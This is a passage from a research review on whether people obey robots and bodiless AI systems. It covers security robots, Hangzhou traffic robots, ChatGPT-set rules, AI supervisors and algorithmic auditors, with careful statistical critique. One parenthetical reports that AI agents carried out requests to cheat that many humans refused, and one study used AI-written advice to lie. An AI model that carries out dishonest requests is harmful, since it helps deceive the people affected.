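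People who ignored the arm-waving robot rated it as slightly more aggressive than those who obeyed it did. Agrawal and Williams suggest that reactance may explain this, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The robot also spread its arms in response to being ignored, so people who ignored it would have seen more of its aggressive behaviour even if that behaviour had no effect on whether they obeyed.

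Agrawal and Williams think people complied out of trust rather than respect for authority, partly because those who obeyed seemed to feel safer around the robot (2.9 compared with 2.3). But on the questionnaire as printed, 5 meant "extremely unsafe", so if people answered it literally, those who obeyed felt less safe than those who didn't. The difference was not significant by a two-sided test, so it is weak support for either explanation.

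The experiment did not compare the robot with a human guard or an unattended sign. It is still useful because most of these people had not been told by a researcher beforehand that the robot was in charge.

### Robots that tell people off

The robot at the door told people about an obstacle before they had done anything wrong. Getting someone to stop what she is already doing may be harder, because she has to accept being corrected as well as being told what to do.

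Takayuki Kanda's group in Japan has tested whether people obey a robot that admonishes them for looking at their phones while walking. In *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019), Mizumaru and colleagues recorded how a human guard approaches people to reprimand them and how the same guard approaches them for a friendly purpose. They then programmed a robot to copy the reprimanding approach. A later paper from the group reports that more pedestrians complied with this robot than with one that approached in a friendly way.

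This is the opposite of the exit experiment's tentative result, but the two don't really conflict. A guard's way of approaching shows that he is addressing you and is on duty, but a robot spreading its arms in front of a door may not make either clear. People seem to respond to a robot that acts like someone doing a job, and there is little evidence that they respond to one that acts angry.

In *Stop Ignoring Me!* (Schneider, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a robot asked 160 pedestrians in a shopping mall to stop using their phones while walking. About half complied and half ignored it. The researchers interviewed 19 of the 160 and explained the refusals with cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs and try to remove the discomfort. A pedestrian who agrees that she shouldn't walk around staring at her phone can do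 this by putting the phone away or by deciding that a robot's reprimand doesn't count.

The team then changed the robot's behaviour to anticipate this excuse and tested it on another 167 people. Significantly fewer ignored it. If this group was compared with the first 160 people, the share who ignored the robot must have fallen from about 50% to 39% or lower, because a smaller drop would not have been significant with groups of this size. Many people may still have ignored it.

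People also ignore robots because they don't care about the rule. In *Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot* (2020), a robot dog approached groups of people on a university campus and in a park during the Covid-19 pandemic and asked them to stay apart. About half of them did. Most of the others glanced at it and walked on. When the researchers asked some of them why, most said the pandemic was not severe enough to require distancing. Others kept away from the robot because it seemed unfriendly. Those who thought distancing unnecessary would presumably have told a human warden the same thing, though they might have been slower to walk away from one.

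*Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) describes the robot guard that seems to have met the least resistance. The researchers interviewed three professional guards about how to manage a queue, dressed a robot in a guard's uniform and ran it for ten days at a children's amusement event. The robot showed people to the end of the queue and corrected those who stood in the wrong place or didn't move forward.

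The team interviewed six visitors whom the robot had corrected, and all six said they had obeyed it. Of 73 others, 66 said they would obey if it corrected them, six said it would depend on the situation and one said no. These figures probably overstate compliance. Six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, and visitors who had just ignored the robot might be less willing to stop and talk about it. One staff member said that some visitors did not line up when the robot asked them to, and thought this was because they couldn't hear it.

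Queuing is also unusually easy to enforce, because people who want a turn benefit from standing in the right place and most have no reason to resist. Four of the six corrected visitors said they obeyed because they realised they had made a mistake. For them the robot worked as a reminder, and its authority hardly mattered. One visitor predicted that people who break the rules on purpose would dismiss the robot's corrections as nagging.

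The uniform may have helped less than the designers hoped. Of the 66 visitors who found the robot's directions good enough to follow, only four mentioned its role or its guard-like appearance, and Edirisinghe and colleagues say they can't tell whether the uniform caused anyone to comply. Earlier studies found that people comply more with a guard in uniform than with an ordinary citizen, even when the request has nothing to do with the guard's job. But people may not assume that a robot in uniform has an employer or training, as a human in uniform usually does.

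Six people also said they would obey because other visitors were watching, and most of them wanted to set a good example for their children. One mother said the robot would annoy her if she were on her own. The results might be quite different among adults leaving a football match.

A robot that only watches may have less effect than one that intervenes. Edirisinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Forlizzi and colleagues in which people who noticed a robot monitoring them judged how capable it was, decided they could get away with misbehaving, and carried on. In another experiment, by Hoffman and colleagues, people felt less guilty about cheating in front of a robot than in front of a human. But Petisca and colleagues found that a robot could reduce cheating by intervening when somebody cheated. This makes sense if people mainly want to know whether the robot has noticed them.

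### Penalties, weapons and smoke

None of the robots in these field experiments could do anything to people who refused. Jois and Wagner (2021) studied a robot that punished people for how they performed a task. According to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025), they found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and may not accept its authority to punish. Edirisinghe and colleagues add that participants liked the punishing robot less and felt less safe around it.

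A person might obey a robot's order but refuse its punishment, for example by stopping when told to and then objecting to a fine. Whether the objection makes any difference depends on whether the penalty requires the person's cooperation. A robot needs that cooperation to make someone repeat a task, but not to send a violation notice.

Studies disagree about whether threats make robots more persuasive. Saunderson and Nejat found that a robot was more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it imposed penalties, but McClurg cites an experiment by Hashemian and colleagues in which people complied more with a robot that used coercive language than with one that offered a reward. The threat in a laboratory is usually the loss of a few points or a small payment, which may irritate people without frightening them.

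The US Air Force has paid for research on robots that can make more serious threats. HDIAC's *Robot Peacekeepers*, an article from a US defence information centre, describes three years of experiments in which people had to buy items from 18 vendors in order in a virtual market. Robots armed with a taser or a pepper-spray pistol stopped the shoppers and demanded personal belongings, and the shoppers had to decide whether to hand them over. The first year's experiment had 153 participants from the United States, China, Japan and Israel, some living in their own country and some abroad. Later experiments did not include Israel.

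The researchers changed the robots' words in the first year, their orders and back-up in the second, and their appearance and weapons in the third. Most participants took longer to decide when the robot was on an offensive patrol, when it had lethal weapons in reserve, or when it looked like a machine rather than a person. People may hesitate because they take a threat seriously, so the delay is not necessarily a sign of resistance. Participants were slower with robots that carried pepper spray, for example, but trusted them more.

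American and Chinese participants generally complied most often. The team suggests that national culture may explain the pattern, but its samples are a poor basis for comparing countries. It recruited participants through college classes, language schools, government laboratories and acquaintances, and collected some data in cafes and churches. HDIAC also reports which groups complied more but not what share of people complied overall, so we can't tell from these results whether people usually obey armed robots.

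A bigger limitation is that participants risked no real loss or injury, because the belongings and the taser were virtual. People who gave up their virtual belongings may have been playing along, and people who refused may have been curious about what the robot would do. The experiments measure how people think one ought to respond to an armed robot at least as much as how they would respond to a real one.

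McClurg's own experiment had a robot confront somebody who was already violent. In a virtual-reality simulation, 150 men from a university played a school shooter in a copy of Columbine High School. They had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as they could. In most conditions, a robot on each floor either raced to where the shooter was about to be or followed five metres behind. Some robots also used flashing lights and a siren, and some added smoke.

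| Robots in the school | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Got in the way, with no lights, siren or smoke | 32.1 |
| Got in the way, with lights and a siren | 29.2 |
| Got in the way, with lights, a siren and smoke | 18.8 |
| Stayed five metres behind, with lights, a siren and smoke | 24.8 |

The most effective robots reduced the number of victims by 47%, and smoke accounted for most of that reduction. The drop from 32.1 to 29.2 victims when the robots added lights and a siren could easily be due to chance. When both used smoke, the difference between robots that got in the shooter's way and robots that stayed behind him could also easily be due to chance.

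The robots in this experiment gave no orders, and participants shot fewer people because they couldn't see properly, not because they had decided to stop, so the experiment doesn't measure obedience. It does show that a robot could stop people from doing what they want without having any authority over them. The PR2 did this slightly by standing in front of the door button, and some people may have used the other exit because that was easier than reaching past the robot. When researchers count how many people give way to a large machine, they need to separate those who accept its instruction from those who can't get past it.

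The men in the simulation were also not in danger. A real attacker could destroy the robot or learn to ignore it, and McClurg plans to study both.

### Hangzhou's traffic robots

Hangzhou has the best-documented police robots that give instructions to the public. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a wheeled robot 1.88 metres tall that makes a traffic officer's arm signals in time with the lights. Its cameras detect e-bike riders without helmets, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing on red, and it politely tells offenders what they are doing wrong. It has no gun and no power to arrest anyone.

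According to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), if somebody ignores three reminders, the robot's system saves a record of the violation and sends it to a police warning centre. A rider who knows this may move back because she agrees with the rule, or because she expects the third reminder to lead to a fine. Cao Hui of SUPCON Information, which makes the robots, told Reuters that the aim was to replace punishment after a violation with a timely reminder. But the rider may feel threatened by a reminder from a machine that reports to the police.

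People's Daily, the newspaper of China's ruling Communist Party, gives one example of obedience. A robot at a road junction told a rider that he had gone past the stop line and asked him to reverse, and he immediately did. The deputy head of the local traffic police squadron was directing traffic there at the time. The rider may not have noticed the officer, but we can't tell from this example whether he would have obeyed the robot if no officer had been there.

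SUPCON, which sells the robots used in Hangzhou, told Reuters that they had helped reduce monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. This is the closest thing to a measured effect from any of these deployments, but Reuters could not verify it, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to a request for comment.

The figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. We would need to know who counted the violations and what happened over the same months at similar junctions without robots, where a new helmet campaign or a change in the weather might have had the same effect. Luo and Li (2026) report in a Hangzhou newspaper article, *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能*, that until an upgrade in September the robots faced in a roughly fixed direction and could watch only one side of a junction. If the robots did the counting, they might have missed riders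 who stopped on another side.

The number of warnings is even weaker evidence of compliance. The city's police put the total at more than 230,000 after four months, as Sheng and Li (2026) report in *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次*. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from the dates on which the figures appeared.

| Date of report | Source of the figure | Warnings since 1 May | New warnings per day |
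|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | People's Daily | 25,000 | 450 |
| 20 August | SUPCON | 170,000 | 2,600 |
| 15 September | Hangzhou traffic police | 230,000 | 2,300 |

The number of daily warnings rose almost sixfold after June, although one might expect it to fall if people were learning to obey the robots. The rise probably reflects how long the robots worked. The 647.7 hours of service that People's Daily reported in June come to about 46 minutes a day for each robot, whereas Luo and Li report an average of more than nine hours a day. Either the robots worked far longer over the summer, or the two reports count hours differently. Some people also receive more than one warning for the same violation, so the 230,000 warnings went to fewer than 230,000 people.

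Luo and Li also report that the robots have reduced officers' workload at key junctions by 30% to 50% at peak times. If this figure is right, it suggests that many people follow the robots' instructions, since officers would otherwise have to repeat them. But the robots also answer tourists' questions and make hand signals, which would save officers time even if every rider ignored the warnings.

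Hangzhou could probably calculate a compliance rate from data it already has. The system has to track whether a violation continues after each of the three reminders, so the city should be able to report how many people corrected themselves after each one and how many never did. Each type of violation would need its own rate, because a rider can back up behind a stop line in a few seconds, but one who left her helmet at home can't obey on the spot unless she gets off and walks. A rider who is over the line also stops breaking the rule when the light turns green, and the system would have to avoid counting this as obedience.

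Even then, the city would need something to compare the rate with. It could turn off the spoken warnings on randomly chosen days but leave the robots in place, to test whether the warnings have any effect beyond the sight of a tall figure in a police cap. On other days, an officer could give the same three reminders. Both tests would be fairly cheap, and the riders would far outnumber the participants in any laboratory experiment on robot authority.

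### Marathons and demonstrations

*“杭警智行”交管机器人亮相全国舞台 用科技的力量守护出行平安* (2026), by Wang, Zheng and Li, reports that Hangzhou's robots were first used live at a half marathon in March and began regular duty in May. At a public demonstration in July, a presenter pretended to cross on red and a robot told him to stop. When he stepped back, it gave him a thumbs-up and thanked him. The presenter was following a script, so the exchange shows only how the designers expect people to behave.

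*Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) describes a different model, a humanoid called Hangxing No.2 made by the local company DEEP Robotics. At the marathon on 1 November, it joined patrols around a sports centre, where it watched for people crossing the road and vehicles cutting in, made traffic signals and broadcast safety advice. The race had 36,000 runners, so it was a chance to see how a dense crowd responds to a robot. However, the article, published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, gives the company's account of what the robot can do and no figures on how many people obeyed it.

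Marathon crowds are also likely to be cooperative. Most spectators want the race to go well and expect closed roads, and human officers and barriers are nearby. Even if nearly everyone there followed a robot's directions, we wouldn't know whether a hostile crowd would.

SUPCON says that nearly 50 of its traffic robots are working in about eight Chinese cities and expects the number to approach 200 by the end of 2026, so their novelty may soon wear off. Passers-by in Hangzhou still stop to photograph the robots, and some may obey them partly because it is fun. It is unclear whether familiarity will make people take the robots more seriously, as ordinary street equipment backed by the police, or teach them that they can safely ignore the first two reminders.

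### Other police and security robots

Many police robots never tell the public what to do. McClurg cites a survey in which law enforcement agencies said they would use robots mainly to inspect dangerous places and as a tool in hostage negotiations. In a negotiation, the officer has the authority, and the robot carries her voice or a camera.

Singapore's current plans are mostly of this kind. Sun (2026) reports in *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* that the government has committed $100 million to a centre for humanoid robots that will work with the Home Team, which comprises the police, prison, civil defence and other public safety services. The robots are supposed to handle chemical leaks, search the scenes of explosions and resupply ambulances. The minister who opened the centre said they would support officers rather than replace them.

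Singapore had earlier tried robots that dealt directly with the public. In 2020 a robot dog in one of its parks played a message asking visitors to keep their distance. In 2021 two wheeled robots patrolled a town centre, looking for smokers, badly parked bicycles and gatherings that broke pandemic rules. Some residents objected to the surveillance.

New York's police stopped using a robot dog in 2021 after public criticism. Two years later they put a Knightscope K5, a rolling security robot covered in cameras, in the Times Square subway station, and withdrew it after a few months. These deployments gave some evidence about whether the public would tolerate such robots, but that is a separate question from whether people obey them, since a commuter can dislike a robot and still keep out of its way, or like it and ignore what it says.

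The US Department of Homeland Security announced in 2022 that it was testing robot dogs for patrols along the border with Mexico. They were mainly meant to carry cameras and sensors over rough ground so that agents would not have to go there. Someone who stops for such a robot, or runs from it, may be reacting to the agents she expects to follow it, so nearly all of its authority would be delegated by them.

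A few robots have carried weapons. HDIAC describes AnBot, a remotely operated robot with a taser that patrolled the airport in Shenzhen, China, in 2016. People presumably respond differently to a robot that can hurt them, but testing this in field experiments would be unethical, and the virtual market is a poor substitute.

The most coercive use in Singapore's plans is in prisons, where robots may search cells and check the yard. Everyone in the field experiments could walk away from the robot, and many did. A prisoner can't walk away, and he knows that officers will come if he refuses to stand aside. He would probably comply almost every time, but we could learn very little from that about whether he accepted orders from a machine.

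## Do people obey AI systems that have no body?

People often obey AI systems that have no body. In the largest experiment on the question, people followed a pointless and costly rule just as often when they believed ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had chosen it as when they believed another person had. But people seem to follow an AI supervisor less readily than a human one when the instruction raises a moral question. Some also cheat more boldly when a machine checks them using rules they can't see.

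Software can't block a door or loom over anyone, so if people obey it, they must have a reason other than a machine's physical presence.

### A rule that costs money

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button, and they kept whatever was left. The screen also showed a minus sign, and the instructions included a rule to press the button after the sign changed to a plus.

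The sign changed after 12 seconds, though participants didn't know in advance how long they would have to wait. Someone who pressed the button at once earned $2, while someone who waited for the plus earned at most 80 cents, so obeying cost $1.20. Participants presumably understood the payoffs, because they had to answer questions about them correctly before starting. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed nobody. The researchers paid each person a bonus for only one of the study's four parts, picked at random. If each part was equally likely to count, following the rule cost about 30 cents on average.

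Suri and colleagues told 487 people that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and told 490 others that another American Prolific user had chosen it. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. The researchers had predicted that more people would follow the rule if a human had chosen it.

Two similar percentages don't prove that there is no difference, so the team also ran an equivalence test. In this test, researchers choose the smallest difference they would care about and check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The team chose 6.7 percentage points. In a related experiment, this was the most that the results could plausibly have shifted because participants were trying to do what they thought the experimenter wanted.

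The standard error of the difference between the groups is the square root of (0.643 × 0.357 / 487 + 0.639 × 0.361 / 490), or about 0.031. Multiplying by 1.645, the usual figure for this test, gives a margin of 5 points. The true difference probably lies between 5 points less compliance with ChatGPT and 5 points more, which is within the 6.7-point limit. A human advantage of 12 or 40 points, as in the two file-renaming studies, would have been clear in these data.

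Suri and colleagues explain why people obey using a model called CRISP, in which compliance (C) depends on respect for rules (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P), or concern for what happens to other people. In the coins task, the incentive was to break the rule, and nobody else was affected. That leaves only respect for rules and social expectations as reasons to wait.

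The team measured both by asking people whether they would follow the rule if different shares of the other participants disapproved of breaking it. With ChatGPT's rule, about 35% said they would follow it whatever the others thought, and 18% said they never would. Another 36% became more willing to follow it as disapproval grew. Overall, 44% would follow the rule if hardly anyone disapproved of breaking it, and 74% would if nearly everyone disapproved.

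The answers to these questions suggest that people may be slightly more willing to follow the human's rule than ChatGPT's. The questions covered five levels of disapproval and five levels of compliance by others, and in all ten cases fewer people were willing to follow ChatGPT's rule, by about 3 percentage points on average. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the same people answered all ten questions, so the results are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

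On an 11-point scale, participants felt 1.75 points less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow Prolific user, and each extra point of closeness went with about 2 percentage points more willingness to comply. Together, these figures predict a gap of about 3.5 percentage points, close to the gap in participants' answers. But no such gap appeared when the coins were actually disappearing.

### Did people obey ChatGPT or just the rule?

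ChatGPT did as well as an anonymous stranger who had no official position, expertise or power over anyone. That is a much weaker comparison than the experimenter in a lab coat, whom 86% of people obeyed in the file-renaming study. A human official might have persuaded far more than 64% of people to wait for the plus sign, which would have made ChatGPT look much less persuasive.

People may also follow a rule like this regardless of who sets it. In related research by Suri's team, compliance hardly changed when people learned that the rule came from the experimenter, a supporter of their own party, a political opponent or a stranger. In earlier experiments with similar tasks, between 51% and 65% of people obeyed. If the source matters so little, ChatGPT's name may not have increased compliance. Participants' opinions of AI also suggest this. On average, they rated their trust in the rule setter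 slightly below the midpoint of the scale, whether it was ChatGPT or a person, and people who liked AI more were no more likely to comply.

In practice, the researchers wrote the rule and put it on the screen. They had asked ChatGPT in 100 separate chats whether it would impose the rule, and the answer was yes in 45. Only 28% of 291 Prolific users said they would impose it. Participants knew none of this, but they knew they were in a study. Some may have waited because they assumed the researchers wanted the rule followed, whoever had chosen it, which would make this another case of delegated authority.

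A third group could settle much of this. Its members would learn that the rule had been picked by rolling a die, so it had no one's authority behind it. If 64% of them still waited, people would be obeying the rule and not whoever set it. A fourth group could receive the rule from someone with real authority, such as the head of the laboratory, to test whether any rule setter makes a difference.

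The coins task is still useful evidence about machine authority, because it shows that many people will give up money to follow a rule with no stated purpose even when they believe a chatbot chose it. Someone who wanted people to follow minor rules would not have to hide that software had written them.

### Supervisors who ask for something wrong, or something good

In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2023), Lanz, Briker and Gerpott found a difference where Suri's team did not. They ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total and found that people were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This held in an experiment where participants' choices affected their pay.

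The first experiment linked the difference to perceived mind, the degree to which people believe that something can think, plan and feel. People saw less of a mind in the AI, which may have made its instructions easier to ignore. Lanz and colleagues next compared two AI supervisors, one of which seemed to have more of a mind than the other, and then two human supervisors who differed in the same way. They also found that the gap between the AI and the human depended on people's age and how readily they comply without objecting.

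People seem to obey AI less than humans even when told to do good, so conscience may not explain why they are less likely to follow its unethical orders. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, ran six experiments with 1,642 people, who imagined working for a company where either a manager or an algorithm supervised them. The supervisor encouraged them to volunteer, give to charity or take part in a sponsored walk. In every experiment, people followed the algorithm's advice less than the manager's.

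In one of them, 180 people first said how many of the year's 832 weekend hours they would spend on environmental work. They then got an email from "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300" recommending 416 hours, and could change their answer. People moved 0.67 of the way from their first answer to the recommendation when it came from the manager, and 0.34 of the way when it came from the algorithm.

This apparently large gap only just reached statistical significance, and it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age, gender and knowledge of AI. The measure can also turn a small change into an extreme score. Someone who planned 400 hours, was advised to plan 416 and then cut her plan to 368 would score −2, because she moved 32 hours in the wrong direction, twice the recommended change of 16. Scores in the algorithm group varied almost three times as much as in the manager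 group, so a few people like this may have pulled its average down. The walking experiment gives steadier figures. When the supervisor recommended 14,000 steps a day, 172 students moved 0.64 of the way toward that target for a human and 0.45 for an AI.

All of these people were imagining a job, so they could promise steps without having to take them. The experiments are better evidence of how people think they should treat an AI supervisor than of what they would actually do.

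Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to evaluation apprehension, the worry that someone will think badly of you. They asked, for example, whether people expected the supervisor to look down on them if they performed poorly. People worried about this less with an algorithm, even though they were told that it assessed their performance every day. With a human boss, a bad rating and a low opinion usually come together, but an employee may not believe that an algorithm that rates her badly also looks down on her.

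Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that AI supervisors have less influence than human ones, whether they ask for ethical or unethical behavior. A company that replaced its managers with software might find it harder to persuade staff to do wrong or to give blood. In the CRISP model's terms, the requests involved concern for other people, which the coins task had deliberately left out, and came from a supervisor whose good opinion might matter.

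The Polish shock experiment, in which people obeyed a robot as often as a professor, may not contradict this. Obedience was so high in both cases that the experiment could have missed a difference. The robot was also in the room and kept prodding people to go on, whereas an email arrives once and is easy to close.

### Advice to lie

People don't always discount a machine's advice on moral questions. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. The payment rose with the number reported, from 50 pence for a one to £3 for a six, although only one person in ten was paid for the roll. Nobody could check an individual's roll, but honest reports should average 3.5 across a large group.

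Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people had written some of the advice, and GPT-J, an open-source language model much weaker than today's chatbots, had generated the rest. The table shows the average report among participants who did not know whether their advice came from a person or from GPT-J.

| Advice | Written by AI | Written by a person |
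|---|---|---|
| Encouraged honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Encouraged lying | 4.59 | 4.58 |

People who got no advice reported 3.98 on average, an exaggeration of about half a point. Advice to lie more than doubled the exaggeration, and advice to be honest had no effect. Advice from the AI and advice from a person worked equally well. Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie didn't reduce the exaggeration, and they reported 4.61 on average. This is discouraging for laws that rely on labelling AI output, although a label may be useful for other reasons.

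The researchers used only advice that two people had judged clear and coherent, so the experiment shows the effect of decent AI advice rather than of GPT-J's unscreened output. That limit matters less now that chatbots write fluently without human screening.

Leib and colleagues found that AI advice corrupted people as much as human advice, while Lanz's team found that people resisted unethical instructions more from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The most likely reason for the difference is that advice to lie gave participants who wanted the £3 an excuse to take it, and AI advice served as an excuse just as well as human advice. Participants also gave the adviser the same share of the responsibility, a little over a quarter, whether it was an AI or a human. An employee who follows a supervisor's unethical instruction may gain only the supervisor's approval, and people seem to value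 a machine's approval less.

This also explains why advice to be honest failed. It asked people to give up money and offered no reason beyond those they already had. So the experiment doesn't show that people defer to AI. If they did, the honest advice should have had some effect too. (Orders can also go from people to machines, and *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* found that AI agents carried out requests to cheat that many human agents refused.)

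### Being checked by a machine

A machine that checks people for cheating changes what they stand to lose. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had 170 students each draw a numbered card and report the number privately. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported. Nearly all the cards were twos, so a typical honest student could win €30, while one who claimed a six could win €90.

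Either the experimenter or a computer program then decided whether to check the winner's card and whether to punish a false report. High reports were more likely to be checked, and big lies were more likely to be punished. A student who drew a two and claimed a six had a 60% chance of being checked and, if checked, a two-thirds chance of having her prize cut to €15. She therefore had a 40% chance of getting €15 and a 60% chance of getting €90, an average of €60. This was twice what she would have earned by reporting the two, so the penalty was a weak deterrent.

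Some students knew all these rules. Others knew only that a human or a machine would make the decisions.

| Who checked, and whether students knew the rules | Honest | Exaggerated | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rules known | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, rules known | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, rules hidden | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, rules hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% |

Students who knew the rules behaved almost identically with a human and a machine. Among those who didn't know them, 18 of 38 (47%) claimed a six with the machine, compared with 9 of 43 (21%) with the human. Because the groups were small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percentage points. The share who cheated at all did not differ significantly among the four groups.

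Hiding the rules made moderate lies rarer with both kinds of checker. This makes sense, because a student who knows that bigger lies are riskier has a reason to tell a moderate one, whereas a student who doesn't know the rules may as well go for the full €90. With a human checker, the students who gave up moderate lies split fairly evenly between honesty and the maximum, but with a machine, nearly all of the shift was towards the maximum.

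Most students in every group said that humans make more mistakes and have more discretion than machines, so they didn't think the machine was easier to fool. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest instead that lying to a machine feels more like a bet than the moral failing of lying to a person. A human still looked at the card in the machine groups, so the contrast may have been weaker than it would be with a fully automatic system.

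Their explanation is close to Xu's, and it may account for much of the pattern in these experiments. People seem to comply more with a human than with an AI when the human is in a position to judge them. The AI did as well as the human when the stranger who supposedly set the coin rule would never learn whether anyone had followed it, and when the people who wrote advice about the die never met those who read it. The human did better as an imagined boss and as an auditor with unknown discretion, and much better as an experimenter sitting across the room from someone renaming files.

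One result doesn't fit the idea that fear of judgement makes people more likely to obey a human than an AI. In the experiment with embarrassing tasks by Schneeberger and colleagues, a human on a video call could judge the participants, yet they obeyed an animated character just as often and felt just as ashamed. Perhaps people feel that a lifelike character is judging them too. Repeating the coins task, but letting the stranger see each decision and send a comment, would directly test whether fear of judgement matters. If it does, compliance should rise for the human's rule and stay the same for ChatGPT's.

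### Workers managed by software

Software supervises many workers, including couriers and ride-hailing drivers. It can cut their pay, which gives them a reason to obey it even if they think it has no right to give orders.

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, created a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. They hired 382 players to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

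Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that rated people by how quickly they progressed paid 18 cents, about 40% less, but its workers did not rate their treatment as less fair, and their motivation did not clearly drop. Another AI manager, trained on ratings by people who had watched videos of the game, paid 11 cents. Its workers rated their treatment as less fair and lost some motivation.

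The 40% cut came to only 33 cents over the whole session. Everyone also received a fixed $7.80, so total pay fell by about 4%. Workers couldn't see what other managers paid, so they didn't know the AI was paying less and could object only to a rating that might be lower than they expected. The experiment also had no human managers who paid as little as the AI, so we can't tell whether workers would have accepted the same pay just as calmly from a person.

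Dong and colleagues think people are less likely to feel insulted by a machine, and a more detailed comparison supports this explanation better. Workers who got a lower rating than they had given themselves felt less fairly treated, but this reaction was weaker when the rating came from the AI that paid 18 cents than when it came from a human. When a human manager delivered ratings after seeing that AI's recommendations, workers reacted about as strongly as they did to a human acting alone. If the researchers are right, the indifference that weakens a machine's moral appeals could also help people accept bad news from it.

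Constant monitoring may produce more resistance than an occasional rating. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) had people come up with ideas while either an AI or a person monitored them. In the AI group, 31% criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% in the human group. The AI group also produced 27% fewer ideas, an average of 6.1 compared with 8.4. This resembles the Polish file-renaming study, in which people stayed with a robot supervisor but worked more slowly. The researchers interpret the lower output as resistance, but stress could also have reduced it. One participant said that the AI had made the task more stressful and less creative.

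Sometimes software gets its authority from a human boss. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam in which people could follow an AI's recommendation or use their own judgement, and managers decided their bonuses. Managers often gave smaller bonuses to people who departed from the AI's advice, even when those people's judgement had produced better results. People learned to follow the AI because they feared being penalised by their managers, though to an observer they would have seemed to be deferring to the machine.

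Field evidence shows that workers both obey and evade the software that manages them. Dong's team cites research on drivers and couriers who work longer hours for less money under algorithmic management, and on others who game the system, stop using the app or organise against it. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite a study of a ride-hailing platform in which drivers treated customers worse when the software controlled them more tightly. They also cite a comparison of Uber and taxi drivers, which found that Uber drivers took more profitable detours when fares were surging, even though the app tracked every journey. These studies don't report how often workers follow a given instruction, and the detours may reflect surge fares more than drivers' views of the software.

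Couriers often don't know which decisions the software will penalize. *Freedom under algorithms* argues that a courier can expect a human manager to understand her reasons for a decision and take them into account, but can't tell how an algorithm will evaluate the same decision or whether it will penalize her. In the auditor experiment, nearly half of the students who faced similar uncertainty claimed the maximum. But each student made only one choice and could not end up losing money. A courier who needs work from the app next week has much more to lose, so the same uncertainty might well make her more careful.

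The argument that an algorithm can't take account of a worker's reasons applies better to older dispatch software than to a manager built on a current language model. Such a manager could ask a courier why she refused a delivery and respond to her answer, which might make people more obedient. Xu's team found that people followed an AI supervisor's advice more when it seemed more human, and Venerina and colleagues found that an AI influenced moral judgements more when it gave reasons. But the courier may also persuade the software to withdraw the instruction, if the company has given it the power to do so.

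## Do people accept machine enforcers as legitimate?

Surveys suggest that people only partly accept machine enforcers as legitimate. They usually rate a police or court decision as somewhat less fair when a machine makes it than when a person does. The gap shrinks when the machine gives specific reasons, and it can disappear when a human reviews the decision, even if the review is cursory. But most of this evidence comes from people who read about somebody else's case. Researchers have rarely asked people who have just taken an order from a machine whether it had a right to give one.

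### Procedural justice

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey the law partly because they fear punishment and partly because they think the authorities act fairly. His theory of *procedural justice* concerns how an authority makes decisions and treats people. People accept a police officer's authority more readily if she lets them give their side, treats them with respect, applies the rules neutrally and seems to have good motives. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial fairness?* that fair treatment persuades people that the officer is at least trying to do the right thing, which makes them more forgiving of a bad result. A driver who gets a ticket can still think the officer was entitled to write it.

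A machine with a fixed script can't listen to anyone's side. One that runs on a language model can reply to an excuse, but people have a voice only if the excuse could change the decision. People do seem to consider a machine's decision process fairer when it includes a hearing. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans about consumer disputes, bail decisions and sentencing, with either a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the procedure as fairer when the person concerned had a hearing, even if the judge was an AI.

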